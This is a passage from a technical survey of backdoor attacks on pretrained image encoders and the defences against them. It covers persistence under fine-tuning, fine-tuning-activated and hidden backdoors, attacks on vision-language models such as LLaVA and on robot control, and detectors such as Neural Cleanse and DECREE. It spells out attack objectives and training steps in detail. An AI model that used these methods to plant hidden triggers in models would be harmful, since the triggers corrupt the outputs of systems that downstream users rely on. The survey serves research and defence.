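Sha and colleagues also studied the learning rate, using ordinary backdoored classifiers that they fine-tuned on clean copies of the original training data. At a rate of 0.0001, the attacks still worked after 100 epochs. At 0.001 they faded gradually, and at 0.1 they disappeared within one epoch, but accuracy also fell. Fine-tuning on the original data generally removed backdoors less well than fine-tuning on a new task. In one case, a backdoor that blends a pattern into the whole image still had a 97.8% success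 rate after 100 epochs. This is consistent with the bound above, because a classifier that already fits its training data has a small gradient, so more training on the same data hardly changes it.

### Retraining only some layers

Users with little data often retrain only the later layers. Yao and colleagues planted their Latent Backdoor at layer 14 of a 16-layer face-recognition network and varied how many layers the user froze. Retraining any layer before the 14th reduced the success rate to 0%. Retraining every layer would therefore stop the attack, but with a fixed amount of data, accuracy on unmarked faces fell as the user retrained more layers.

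*TrojanZoo* (2020), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, also compared partial with full fine-tuning. One attack's success rate dropped by 62.5% from partial to full fine-tuning, but Latent Backdoor's changed less. This is hard to reconcile with the 0% success rate that Yao and colleagues found, and suggests that the result depends heavily on the network and the training settings.

Fine-tuning changes only a network's weights, so it cannot remove a backdoor that lies outside them. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an attack that builds the response to the trigger into the architecture, the fixed operations that use the weights. In one test, a user fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on a smaller set of Belgian ones. A BadNets backdoor faded slowly, and a "handcrafted" one disappeared after one epoch. The architectural backdoor remained, although the class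 it produced sometimes changed. The attack works only if the user accepts the supplier's architecture along with the weights.

### Three attacks after 20 epochs

Wang and colleagues, who designed TransTroj, ran the broadest comparison. They planted backdoors in three networks pretrained on ImageNet, then fully fine-tuned each for 20 epochs on six tasks. Each cell of the table gives the success rates for two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, followed by the rate for a transformer, ViT-B/16.

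| User's task | BadEncoder | NeuBA | TransTroj |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.81 / 9.64 / 0.09% | 13.74 / 57.17 / 81.95% | 100 / 99.51 / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.12 / 3.81 / 0.41% | 4.62 / 49.35 / 78.19% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| GTSRB | 5.75 / 5.71 / 0.25% | 7.71 / 53.29 / 67.91% | 100 / 94.03 / 100% |
| Caltech 101 | 1.04 / 58.99 / 0.06% | 9.85 / 63.88 / 64.92% | 98.68 / 93.95 / 99.36% |
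| Caltech 256 | 26.87 / 33.59 / 0.07% | 2.92 / 48.69 / 56.30% | 98.79 / 91.47 / 99.80% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 81.28 / 75.14 / 0.11% | 4.47 / 60.53 / 64.98% | 99.73 / 99.07 / 100% |

BadEncoder's success rate is below 10% in 13 of the 18 cases. The five exceptions are all on the three smallest datasets, which are the two Caltech sets and the pet set. The pet set has 3,680 training pictures against 50,000 for CIFAR-10, so at the same batch size, 20 epochs update the weights less than a tenth as many times. Its pictures of cats and dogs also resemble those in ImageNet. Both facts would keep the weights near their starting values, but a small dataset does not guarantee that the backdoor survives, since BadEncoder's success rate is 1.04% on Caltech 101 with ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the exceptions.

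Simple forgetting probably doesn't explain the BadEncoder results for ViT-B/16 either. On CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.09%, again far below 10%, although the network classified 97.85% of unmarked pictures correctly.

NeuBA's rates ranged from 2.92% to 81.95% and could change greatly during training. On Caltech 256, for example, the rate was 97.33% after the second epoch and 46.32% after the twelfth. NeuBA's results are not fully comparable with those of the other two attacks. Before any attack, the ResNet-18 used for NeuBA reached 60.43% accuracy on the pet set, while the one used for the other two reached 88.09%. NeuBA was also designed for two-class tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to extend it.

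### How TransTroj's backdoor persists

Wang and colleagues reason that a white square is easily forgotten because the user's pictures contain nothing like it. Their remedy is a trigger that already looks like the target class to the clean encoder f. They average f's embeddings of ten web photographs of the target class to get a reference embedding r. In the first stage, they leave the encoder alone and search for a faint pattern e, added to the whole picture, that solves

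$$\max_{e}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}s\big(f(x\oplus e),\,r\big)\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert e\rVert_\infty\le\xi$$

The constraint means that no pixel value changes by more than ξ. In the second stage, they fix the pattern and change the encoder to complete the match:

$$\max_{f'}\;\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\,r\big)+\lambda\,s\big(f'(x),\,f(x)\big)\Big]$$

The two terms serve the same purposes as BadEncoder's L0 and L2. TransTroj does not need L1 because r comes from the clean encoder and stays fixed.

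They argue that the initial resemblance is independent of the backdoor, and that fine-tuning therefore leaves it unaltered. This goes too far, since fine-tuning can change the encoder's response to any pattern. But a user who wants to recognise sunflowers has to train on sunflowers, and training on these clean images helps maintain the backdoor because it encourages the network to keep using the features that the trigger imitates.

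Their test of different triggers supports this. They repeated the attack on ResNet-18 with "sunflower" as the target, changing only the trigger, and again fine-tuned the whole network.

| Trigger | CIFAR-100 | Caltech 101 | Caltech 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised pattern | 100.00% | 98.68% | 98.79% |
| Regular stripes | 1.43% | 90.61% | 74.69% |
| Square patch | 68.84% | 10.94% | 6.29% |
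| Random noise | 1.54% | 19.64% | 0.84% |

The stripes and the patch each kept working on some tasks after retraining, but an attacker could not have predicted which ones. The optimised trigger kept working on all three tasks. On Caltech 101, its success rate fell only from 99.71% after the first epoch to 98.68% after the twentieth.

Wang and colleagues do not report how often their triggers work on clean encoders, so it is unclear how much of the success comes from the altered weights and how much from the trigger pattern itself. A pattern that a clean encoder represents as sunflowers might fool a classifier built on that encoder without any tampering. The triggers were also much less effective when they were made less visible by lowering the limit on pixel changes from 10 brightness levels to 3.

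The success rate still depended on the reference. It was as low as 6.43% on CIFAR-10 when the reference was a single dog photograph, because the user's classifier misclassified that photograph. Accuracy on unmarked pictures usually stayed within one percentage point of the clean network's, but on the pet set it fell by about 3.5 points for both VGG-11 and ViT-B/16. The user's learning rates were low (0.0001 or less), so the experiments do not show whether the backdoor would survive more aggressive fine-tuning.

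### Backdoors that fine-tuning switches on

TransTroj's backdoor is already active when the encoder is released, so a user who tests the encoder before adopting it might find it. Latent Backdoor partly avoids this problem because the released classifier lacks the target class, but it relies on layers staying frozen when the user retrains the model. Some later attacks instead use the user's training to activate the backdoor.

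*Hibernated Backdoor* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2022) did this by linking the gradients of clean and malicious pictures. In the expansion above, a step that reduces the user's loss also reduces the backdoor loss when g_u · g_b is positive. The attacker maximises the mutual information between the two gradients, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other, rather than maximising this product directly. The attacker alternates this with ordinary training and with "patching", in which the network learns to give pictures with the trigger their correct labels. Patching makes the trigger temporarily harmless, but the gradients remain linked.

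On handwritten digits, fine-tuning raised the attack's success rate from 0.16% to 98.22%. In another test, the success rate rose as the user retrained more layers, whereas Latent Backdoor's fell. Ning and colleagues also built a version that is activated only by fine-tuning on particular data, in this case digits with a white border. Fine-tuning on ordinary digits left the success rate at 0.44%, while fine-tuning on bordered digits raised it to 99.84%. A company that fine-tuned the model on its own data as a precaution and then tested it would find nothing, but a customer who later fine-tuned it on the right kind of data would activate the backdoor.

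These results assume that the attacker can collect pictures distributed like the user's. In the digit experiment, both came from the same dataset.

*Watch your steps* (2025) presents FAB, a related attack on language models. It uses meta-learning, which trains a model so that a little further training will change it in a chosen way. The attacker chooses a harmful behaviour, and the paper reports that fine-tuning on any dataset is likely to activate it.

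### Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested whether such attacks work when the user fine-tunes all of an image encoder's weights for a task very different from the pretraining task. Most of the attacks failed, so the researchers proposed their own, called Poison-then-Hide. The attacker has some labelled images for the same kind of task as the user's and carries out the attack in three stages.

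First, the attacker simulates the user by fine-tuning several copies of a clean network, then searches for one faint pattern that pushes all the copies, but not the original, towards the target class. Next, the attacker trains the network on both the backdoor and the user's kind of task, while keeping its behaviour close to the original. Finally, the attacker trains it to suppress its response to the trigger until another class scores higher than the target. The response returns when the user fine-tunes the network on clean data.

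In the remote-sensing test, the user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 encoder, pretrained on ImageNet, on RESISC, a set of aerial scenes in 45 classes. The target class was "parking lot". The attack's success rate rose from 0.01% before fine-tuning to 87.05% after, with 92.87% accuracy on unmarked scenes.

Before fine-tuning, the network's accuracy on these scenes was 2.09%, no better than guessing among 45 classes. The 0.01% success rate therefore shows that the released network almost never predicted the target class, but it does not show that the embeddings were free of the backdoor. Training a new head on the frozen encoder would test the embeddings more directly, but Jin and colleagues do not report doing so.

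The table gives results for all five settings in which the attacker's and the user's pictures were separate samples from the same source. The last column shows the best of the rival attacks that aim at a chosen class.

| Encoder and task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Best rival after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 7.24% | 54.10% | 53.81% |
| ResNet-50, aerial scenes | 0.01% | 87.05% | 22.40% |
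| CLIP, aerial scenes | 6.11% | 60.41% | 2.10% |
| ResNet-50, tumour detection | 57.63% | 97.78% | 97.42% |
| CLIP, tumour detection | 12.90% | 73.30% | 59.88% |

The paper's results section gives 64% as the average margin by which Poison-then-Hide beats its rivals, though the introduction seems to present this figure as a success rate. The detailed results do not reproduce it. Over the five settings, the success rate after fine-tuning averages about 75%, and the lead over the average rival is about 40 percentage points. Most of this lead comes from aerial scenes. The best rival did practically as well on house numbers, and on tumours with ResNet-50. On house numbers, however, FAB's backdoor was already visible before fine-tuning, with a success rate of 99.94%.

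### Other hospitals, other satellite pictures and the flip rate

An attacker will rarely have images from the user's own source. Jin and colleagues tested two moderate mismatches between data sources. In the first, the user fine-tuned on Camelyon17 tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth. In the second, the attacker had RESISC images, and the user trained and tested on UC Merced, another aerial dataset that includes parking lots. They also added Meta's DINOv2 to the encoders they tested.

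| Encoder | Fourth hospital, success rate | Lead in flip rate | UC Merced, success rate | Lead in flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 91.94% | 8.55 points | 94.11% | 69.52 points |
| CLIP | 73.32% | 17.33 points | 61.04% | 48.29 points |
| DINOv2 | 71.54% | 17.32 points | 55.78% | 34.45 points |

The leads are measured against the best competing targeted attack. They show that the attack can transfer between related datasets, but not equally reliably. For CLIP on UC Merced, the flip rate averaged 48.91% over five runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±17 percentage points. In a separate comparison over ten paired runs, the advantage over FAB for CLIP on the hospital images was not statistically significant (p = 0.0625).

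The usual success rate can overstate an attack's effect on a two-class task, as Latent Backdoor's results on these tissue images showed. FAB is a less extreme case. On ResNet-50, its usual success rate is 87.75% and its flip rate is 58.34%. Suppose half the images show no tumour, and the classifier still gives all of these the target label, "no tumor", when the trigger is added. They add 50 points to the usual rate even though the attack didn't change their labels. The other 37.75 points come from tumour images, about 75.5% of which are labelled "no tumor" with the trigger. The flip rate is lower still because it also excludes tumours the classifier had already missed without the trigger.

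Poison-then-Hide leads FAB in this test by about 4 points on the usual rate and by more than 13 on the flip rate, where it reaches 71.81%. The choice of measure matters less on UC Merced, which has 21 classes. There, Poison-then-Hide on ResNet-50 has a usual rate of 94.11% and a flip rate of 87.46%. For DINOv2 on the hospital images, the usual rate is 71.54%, but the attack changed the diagnosis in only 40.47% of the tumour images.

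Jin and colleagues also tried LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. With a ResNet-18 on images of house numbers, the attack's success rate was 54.98%, about the same as with full fine-tuning, although the user trained only 2.54% of the parameters. The backdoor can evidently reappear without a change to every weight, but one run on one small network is weak evidence about LoRA in general.

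### Why the backdoor comes back

The trigger seems to be one of the two design choices that matter most. When Jin and colleagues replaced their optimised pattern with random noise, waves or Latent Backdoor's trigger, the attack worked before the hiding stage but fine-tuning largely erased it. A trigger optimised against a single simulated user was also unreliable, and optimising it against several made it much more reliable.

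The second is training on a task like the user's while planting the backdoor. Among saved versions of the network with similarly strong backdoors, those with higher accuracy on the aerial scenes tended to have higher success rates after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then shares features with the ordinary task and is therefore harder for clean training to overwrite. Learning the task isn't enough by itself, since Hibernated Backdoor reached 68% accuracy on the same scenes but had a success rate of only 12.30% after fine-tuning.

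They also prove a condition under which a backdoor that works on a simulated user will work on the real one. Let κ be the smallest margin by which the target class wins on a marked picture in the simulation. The real classifier gives the same label if

$$\kappa>\sqrt2\,C\left[(1+\eta M)^T d_0+\frac{\rho}{M}\Big((1+\eta M)^T-1\Big)\right]$$

where C limits how fast the scores change with the weights, d₀ is the initial distance between the two networks' weights, and ρ is the largest difference between the gradients of their losses. This resembles the margin argument for BadEncoder, with distance between weights in place of distance between embeddings. But the factor (1 + ηM)^T grows very quickly. It is about 2.7 when ηMT is 1 and about 22,000 when ηMT is 10, provided each step is small. The guarantee therefore covers only brief or gentle fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues say plainly that their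 theorems do not explain how clean training reactivates the backdoor.

### Where Poison-then-Hide fails

The attack needs the user's pictures to look somewhat like the attacker's, which is why its flip rate fell from 45.22% when the user fine-tuned on house numbers to 0.04% when the user fine-tuned on MNIST. The user's MNIST classifier was 99.39% accurate. It labelled 10.32% of the pictures as the target digit without the trigger and 10.37% with it.

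The backdoor can also disappear if the user trains on the same pictures the attacker used. Jin and colleagues gave the user clean, correctly labelled copies of the attacker's doctored pictures. With no overlap, the attack's success rate was 99.65%. With a quarter of the pictures, it averaged 46.66% but varied greatly between runs, and with all of them it was zero. The trigger changes each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, so each clean copy is nearly identical to a picture the attacker had given a false label. An attacker can avoid this by using private pictures, but one who uses a popular public dataset can't be sure the user won't train on it too.

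## Experiments on vision-language models built on a backdoored encoder

An attacker who controls a vision-language model's image encoder can choose a target picture and alter the encoder so that the model describes that picture whenever the trigger is present. The target is a picture rather than a label because the model answers in free text. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tested such an attack, called BadVision, on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4.

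### How a picture reaches the language model

The encoder in a vision-language model divides a picture into small squares and computes a vector of features for each. A network called the projector converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes how the system then joins the picture's vectors and the question's vectors into one sequence, from which the language model generates its answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder turns a photograph of a bus into the features of a cat on a rug, no other part of the system has any information about the bus.

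Many developers freeze the encoder because further training could make it worse. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder (ViT-L, for 336 × 336 pixel images) and MiniGPT-4 uses a larger encoder, EVA ViT-G. Both stay frozen while the rest of the model is trained. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) describes medical models for microscope slides that also use a fixed encoder, computing each slide's features once. It warns that any trace of the patient or hospital in those features becomes a permanent input to the language model. The paper is about leaked test data, but a backdoor would pass through in the same way, so a single altered encoder could affect every model built on it.

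### Why a picture is a harder target than a label

To fool a classifier, the attacker only has to move marked pictures to the right side of a decision boundary. Photographs of two different cats can have quite different embeddings and still both get the label "cat". A vision-language model may also describe the cat's colour, its position and the room around it, so the attacker has to reproduce those details too. According to Liu and Zhang, the attacker also has to control more than 40,000 numbers in the features that such models use, compared with about 512 in a typical classification embedding.

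Liu and Zhang first tried two existing attacks that poison CLIP's training data. Neither raised the average similarity between pictures containing the trigger and the target picture by more than 0.033. They attribute this to the attacks tying the trigger to a caption, which contains few of the target picture's details. An attacker who sets the training loss can target the picture's features directly.

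### How BadVision alters the encoder

The attacker needs the clean encoder f, a target picture x\* and a shadow dataset D, here 5,000 ordinary photographs. The attacker knows nothing about the language model or what people will use it for. As in TransTroj, the attacker first optimises a faint pattern e against the clean encoder, here changing no pixel value by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attacker then fixes the pattern and trains the altered encoder f′ to minimise

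$$-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\Big[s\big(f'(x\oplus e),f(x^*)\big)+s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)+s\big(f'(x\oplus\delta),f(x\oplus\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first two terms serve the same purposes as BadEncoder's L0 and L2, and the third is new. Backdoor training tends to make an encoder oversensitive, so that patterns other than the trigger also give unrelated pictures similar features. During training, the program keeps searching for such a pattern, δ, and the third term trains the encoder to respond to it as the clean encoder would. This is meant to defeat detectors that look for the oversensitivity.

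### Success in captions

Liu and Zhang used 10,000 pictures from five datasets and asked the models to caption them. They counted an attack as successful if the caption of a marked picture mentioned the main concept of the target picture. The similarities below are averages over the five datasets, and the success rates are the lowest and highest among them.

| Encoder and model | Attack | Marked pictures, similarity to target | Unmarked pictures, similarity to clean features | Success rate |
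| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, LLaVA | Faint pattern, clean encoder | 0.56 | unchanged | 10–53% |
| CLIP, LLaVA | BadEncoder | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0–4% |
| CLIP, LLaVA | BadVision | 0.85 | 0.95 | 100% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | Faint pattern, clean encoder | 0.54 | unchanged | 0–3% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | BadEncoder | 0.72 | 0.87 | 99–100% |
| EVA, MiniGPT-4 | BadVision | 0.76 | 0.87 | 98–99% |

The rows for a clean encoder provide a control that the TransTroj experiments lacked. With clean encoders, a faint pattern of the same maximum strength succeeded 25% of the time on average for CLIP and 2% for EVA, so most of BadVision's effect comes from the altered weights. Huang and colleagues later ran BadVision on LLaVA-1.5 and measured a success rate of 99%.

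The success criterion is lenient for an attack meant to reproduce a picture in detail. A caption counts if it gets the main concept right, which is close to classification. The published examples suggest that some details do carry over. MiniGPT-4 described quite different pictures as a cat on a rug, looking up at the camera, with a toy in its paw. When the trigger was added to a street scene with cars waiting at a red light, the larger LLaVA model answered that the driver could keep going and turn left because the road was clear. Liu and Zhang do not measure how often such details or follow-up answers match the target picture.

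### Scores on eight benchmarks

The experiments also measured how much the trigger harms ordinary use. Three benchmarks score captions by their agreement with captions written by people, two score answers to questions about pictures, and three versions of the POPE test measure whether a model can tell if a named object is present. "Unmarked" and "marked" both refer to models with the BadVision encoder.

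| Benchmark | LLaVA, clean encoder | Unmarked | Marked | MiniGPT-4, clean encoder | Unmarked | Marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO captions | 91.2 | 86.6 | 1.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 5.2 |
| Flickr30k captions | 71.8 | 67.1 | 0.6 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 4.4 |
| VizWiz captions | 83.2 | 79.3 | 1.8 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 6.0 |
| GQA questions | 62.3 | 61.7 | 34.4 | 31.7 | 37.2 | 27.0 |
| VQAv2 questions | 78.5 | 78.4 | 35.1 | 26.8 | 29.0 | 25.6 |
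| POPE, adversarial | 83.7 | 83.6 | 1.2 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 59.6 |
| POPE, popular | 85.5 | 85.4 | 1.2 | 76.0 | 74.8 | 59.6 |
| POPE, random | 86.9 | 86.8 | 1.2 | 83.0 | 82.9 | 61.6 |

Liu and Zhang report that the trigger causes an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA, but this figure does not match the individual scores. Dividing each drop in score by the clean score and averaging over the eight benchmarks gives about 86% for LLaVA and 45% for MiniGPT-4.

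The gap between the two models is probably smaller than it looks. POPE reports F1, which gives no credit for a correct "no". A model that always answers "no" scores 0, and one that always answers "yes" scores about 67 if the object is present in half the questions. LLaVA's 1.2 and MiniGPT-4's 60 or so are both what one would expect from a model with no useful information about the real picture, and they differ mainly in which answer the model tends to give. On the question benchmarks, MiniGPT-4 was so inaccurate to begin with that its score could not fall much. LLaVA's remaining 35% is inflated by yes-or-no questions, which make up more than a third of the total. It got 54% of those right, close to guessing, and only 14.73% of the open-ended ones.

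The backdoor lowered LLaVA's caption scores on unmarked pictures by 3.9 to 4.7 points and barely changed its other scores. A developer who compared the caption scores with published ones might notice the drop, but could easily attribute it to something else.

BadVision also has an untargeted version, which pushes the features of marked pictures away from their normal values instead of towards a target. It took two hours to train and reduced LLaVA's scores on five benchmarks to almost zero. The answers were often fragments such as "The word", so a user would quickly see that something was wrong.

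### From one LLaVA to another

Liu and Zhang altered the encoder once and tested it in both the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA. On 2,000 COCO pictures, the attack success rate was 100% in both versions, and no unmarked picture activated the backdoor. This is expected because both versions use the same CLIP encoder. An attacker who plants a backdoor in the language model instead has to repeat the work for each size. Because the two versions are closely related, the result is only modest evidence about unrelated models that share an encoder.

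The BadVision paper does not mention retraining the projector, so the researchers apparently put the altered encoder into already trained vision-language models. A developer starting from the altered encoder would instead train a projector on its features. This difference would probably matter little, because BadVision barely changes the features of ordinary images, but the experiment does not test it.

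In a separate test, Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the altered CLIP encoder for three passes over 30,000 clean Flickr pictures, and the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time. The trigger itself may be easier to destroy, since they found that changes made to pictures as they spread online can erase it. They leave designing a sturdier invisible trigger as an open problem.

### BadEncoder's failure on CLIP

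The results for BadEncoder are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. On classifiers built on CLIP, it had succeeded more than 99% of the time with little loss of accuracy. On LLaVA, Liu and Zhang's adapted version had an average success rate of 2.2% and severely degraded the model's output even without the trigger. The COCO caption score fell from 91.2 to 3.5, and LLaVA described a parked aeroplane as a large dark dog. Yet on MiniGPT-4, the same attack had an average success rate of 99.4% and harmed performance without the trigger about as little as BadVision did.

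The difficulty of the task cannot be the main reason, because the task was the same for both models and does not explain the damage to unmarked pictures, whose features had an average similarity of only 0.55 to the clean encoder's. BadEncoder's third loss is meant to prevent this damage, so the training itself must have gone wrong. The task may have made the damage worse, because a projector trained on the clean encoder, unlike a new head, cannot adapt to shifted features.

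Liu and Zhang suggest that CLIP has too little capacity, compared with EVA, to learn BadEncoder's backdoor and keep working normally. One of their own experiments casts doubt on this, because CLIP learned a similar backdoor, at least in part, without collapsing. They trained it without optimising the trigger and without the third BadVision term, which leaves something close to BadEncoder's method. Unmarked pictures kept a similarity of 0.955 to their clean features, and marked pictures reached 0.658 to the target, higher than with BadEncoder. Liu and Zhang do not report caption success for this version, so it might not have fooled LLaVA.

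The remaining possible explanation is how Liu and Zhang set up the baseline. The size of the white square is probably not the cause. They gave it the same total strength as their faint pattern, which works out at roughly 3 to 6% of the picture, and Jia and colleagues had used 5%. The learning rate is a more likely cause. Jia and colleagues lowered it to 10⁻⁶ for CLIP. Liu and Zhang list 10⁻⁵ for backdoor training and give no separate value for BadEncoder. If they also used 10⁻⁵ for BadEncoder, the baseline's rate was ten times the one that had worked before. The two groups also used different CLIP encoders, since the one Jia and colleagues used took pictures of 224 × 224 pixels.

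Poor tuning therefore seems the most likely cause, but these experiments cannot confirm it. A test would apply BadEncoder to one CLIP encoder at several learning rates, then test each resulting encoder in both a classifier and LLaVA. The 2.2% result is weak evidence that vision-language models resist older attacks, and the 99.4% result on EVA is fairly good evidence that some are vulnerable to them.

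### Video segmentation

In video segmentation, a model outlines an object and follows it from frame to frame. The user indicates the object with a click, a box or a drawn outline, and a decoder combines this prompt with the encoder's features. In *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked SAM2, a widely used model of this kind, and counted an attack as successful when the model produced an empty outline, as if no object were there.

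The full attack, BadVSFM, alters the encoder and then the decoder. The first stage, which was also tested alone, trains the encoder much as BadEncoder does, with a target image as the reference. The quality score in the table is the average overlap between predicted and true outlines on unmarked video. A score of 1 means perfect overlap.

| Prompt | Success, encoder altered | Quality, clean model | Quality, encoder altered | Quality, full attack |
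| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Click | 94.4% | 0.642 | 0.389 | 0.556 |
| Box | 94.5% | 0.902 | 0.726 | 0.852 |
| Drawn outline | 39.5% | 0.909 | 0.865 | 0.895 |

Altering the encoder alone made objects disappear, but when objects were marked with clicks, it also reduced the model's normal quality by 39%, which a user would notice. Retraining the decoder recovered much of the loss. The attack worked least well when objects were marked with a drawn outline. Zhang and colleagues explain that the outline gives the model the object's true shape in the first frame, which limits what a misleading encoder can do. An encoder's supplier may therefore have less control over systems that have a second good source of information.

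### Robot control

Vision-language-action models take camera pictures and written instructions and output movements for a robot. *BadVLA* (2025) presents an attack on OpenVLA, one such model, that puts the backdoor in the perception module. The attack uses no target picture. Training keeps the module's features for ordinary scenes close to the original and pushes the features for scenes with the trigger, such as a red mug, as far away as possible. The attacker then freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the model on clean data. When the mug appears, the later parts receive features unlike any in their training, and the robot moves incorrectly.

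The paper's attack success rate combines how much of the robot's ability the trigger destroys with how much the robot retains without the trigger. In one set of tasks, the robot completed 96.7% with the original model and 95.0% with the altered one, but none when a coloured block triggered the attack. The attack success rate is therefore 95.0 / 96.7, or 98.2%. Average rates for the three kinds of trigger ranged from 96.1% to 98.3%. The attacker can make the robot fail but cannot choose what it does instead.

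An altered perception module of this kind would not work as a direct replacement for the original. Without the second stage of training, the robot failed every task, with or without the trigger. But the second stage uses only clean data and keeps the perception module frozen, as an honest developer might. A developer who trained a new controller on the altered module could plausibly reproduce the backdoor without knowing it, although in the experiment the attacker carries out both stages.

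The evidence conflicts on whether the backdoor survives later training. In *BadVLA*'s tests, it remained highly effective after fine-tuning on new tasks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, object that the attack relies on the attacker influencing the user's training. When they fine-tuned on clean data, as an ordinary user would, the attack's success rate averaged 31.7%.

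They also found that fine-tuning changes the vision backbone 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements. The backdoor may therefore have faded because those later parts adapted to the strange features, rather than because the encoder stopped responding to the trigger. Zhou and colleagues reached 95.3% with their own attack, but it alters the vision backbone, the projector and the language model together, so it does not show how much a supplier could achieve by altering only the encoder.

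Backdoored encoders remain largely untested in medical imaging. Zhang and colleagues included two medical versions of SAM2 but tested them on ordinary video, and *BAPLe++* (2026) studies medical models that have a backdoor in the prompts and an unaltered encoder.

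## Tests of methods that detect backdoored encoders and inputs

A user who distrusts a provider can examine the finished classifier, the encoder alone, or each image the deployed system receives. Scanning the classifier or the encoder can reveal a backdoor before anyone uses it, but most scans need the weights. Checks on incoming images can work from the encoder's output alone, but they cannot detect a backdoor until an attacker sends an image containing the trigger.

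### Scanning a finished classifier

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, starts from the idea that a backdoor makes its target class unusually easy to reach. For each class in turn, a program searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign pictures of every other kind to that class. In a clean classifier, these patches should be of similar size. In a backdoored one, the patch for the target class should be much smaller, because something like the trigger is enough. The anomaly index measures how unusual the patch size a_c of class c is:

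$$\text{index}_c=\frac{|a_c-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the patch sizes from their median, and the constant makes the index roughly comparable to a number of standard deviations. If the median patch covers 60 pixels, the MAD is 8 and the patch for "truck" covers 20, the index is 40 / (1.4826 × 8), or 3.4. An index above 2 marks the classifier as backdoored.

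Jia and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, which flags a classifier when its anomaly index exceeds 2, on three classifiers built on encoders with BadEncoder's backdoor. The indices were 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for STL10, so it missed all three. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught the traffic-sign classifier, but Jia and colleagues give no indices for clean classifiers, so their results don't show how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause.

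Feng and colleagues got a partly different result with three classifiers built on an encoder whose backdoor targeted the digit "one". Neural Cleanse flagged the house-number classifier, with an index of 2.18, but not the STL10 classifier (1.23) or the traffic-sign classifier (1.49). A second scanner, ABS, showed the same pattern. Jia and colleagues' house-number classifier also had "one" as its target but scored 1.34 on Neural Cleanse, so the outcome seems to vary between trained models.

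Feng and colleagues attribute the two misses to the absence of the target class from those tasks. This may not fully explain them, because the trigger should still push marked images towards some unintended label, which a scanner could in principle detect. But the scan worked only for the task the attacker had in mind, and someone vetting an encoder for general use does not know which task that is.

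### Training a network to recognise backdoors

MNTD needs no assumption about what a trigger looks like. The defender trains many clean and many backdoored networks, called shadow models, and feeds them the same set of pictures. Another network, the meta-classifier, learns to identify the backdoored shadow models from their outputs. Training also adjusts the pictures to make clean and backdoored models as easy to distinguish as possible.

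Jia and colleagues trained 200 clean and 200 backdoored shadow classifiers and tested the method on 20 classifiers, half of them built on a BadEncoder encoder. Over 50 meta-classifiers, the average accuracy was 0.50 with a standard deviation of zero, the same result as labeling every classifier the same way. They suspect that the method failed because BadEncoder does not interfere with how the classifier is trained. The backdoored shadow classifiers had learned their backdoors during that training.

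They then adapted MNTD to examine encoders directly. The backdoored shadow models were made with BadEncoder itself, which should have given this version an advantage, but its average accuracy was 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The test set had only six encoders, three of them clean, so changing one classification moves the accuracy by 17 percentage points. The result shows that the detector is not reliable, though it could still be slightly useful.

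More shadow models might help, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The method's inventors tried as many as 2,048 of each kind. But Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours for creating one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning, so creating 2,048 of them one after another would take more than 11 years. An attack like BadEncoder is faster because it starts from a finished encoder, but the defender would still have to pretrain the clean encoders.

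### DECREE's search for a collapse

DECREE, which Feng and colleagues published in 2023, tests an encoder without needing classes or labels. It relies on their finding that a trigger gives unrelated pictures nearly identical embeddings. A clean encoder can also produce nearly identical embeddings, but only if a pattern covers a large part of every picture. DECREE therefore searches for the smallest pattern that has this effect, and treats a very small one as evidence of a backdoor.

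The search begins with a batch of unlabelled pictures, a random pattern t and a mask a. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the picture there:

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t$$

At each step, the program applies the same mask and pattern to all N pictures in the batch, computes their embeddings and averages the cosine similarity s over all pairs. It then adjusts a and t by gradient descent to solve

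$$\min_{a,t}\;\lVert a\rVert_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}s\big(f(x'_p),f(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values. Finally, the program divides this sum by the largest value it could have, which gives the pattern's relative size. If the result is below 0.1, DECREE flags the encoder.

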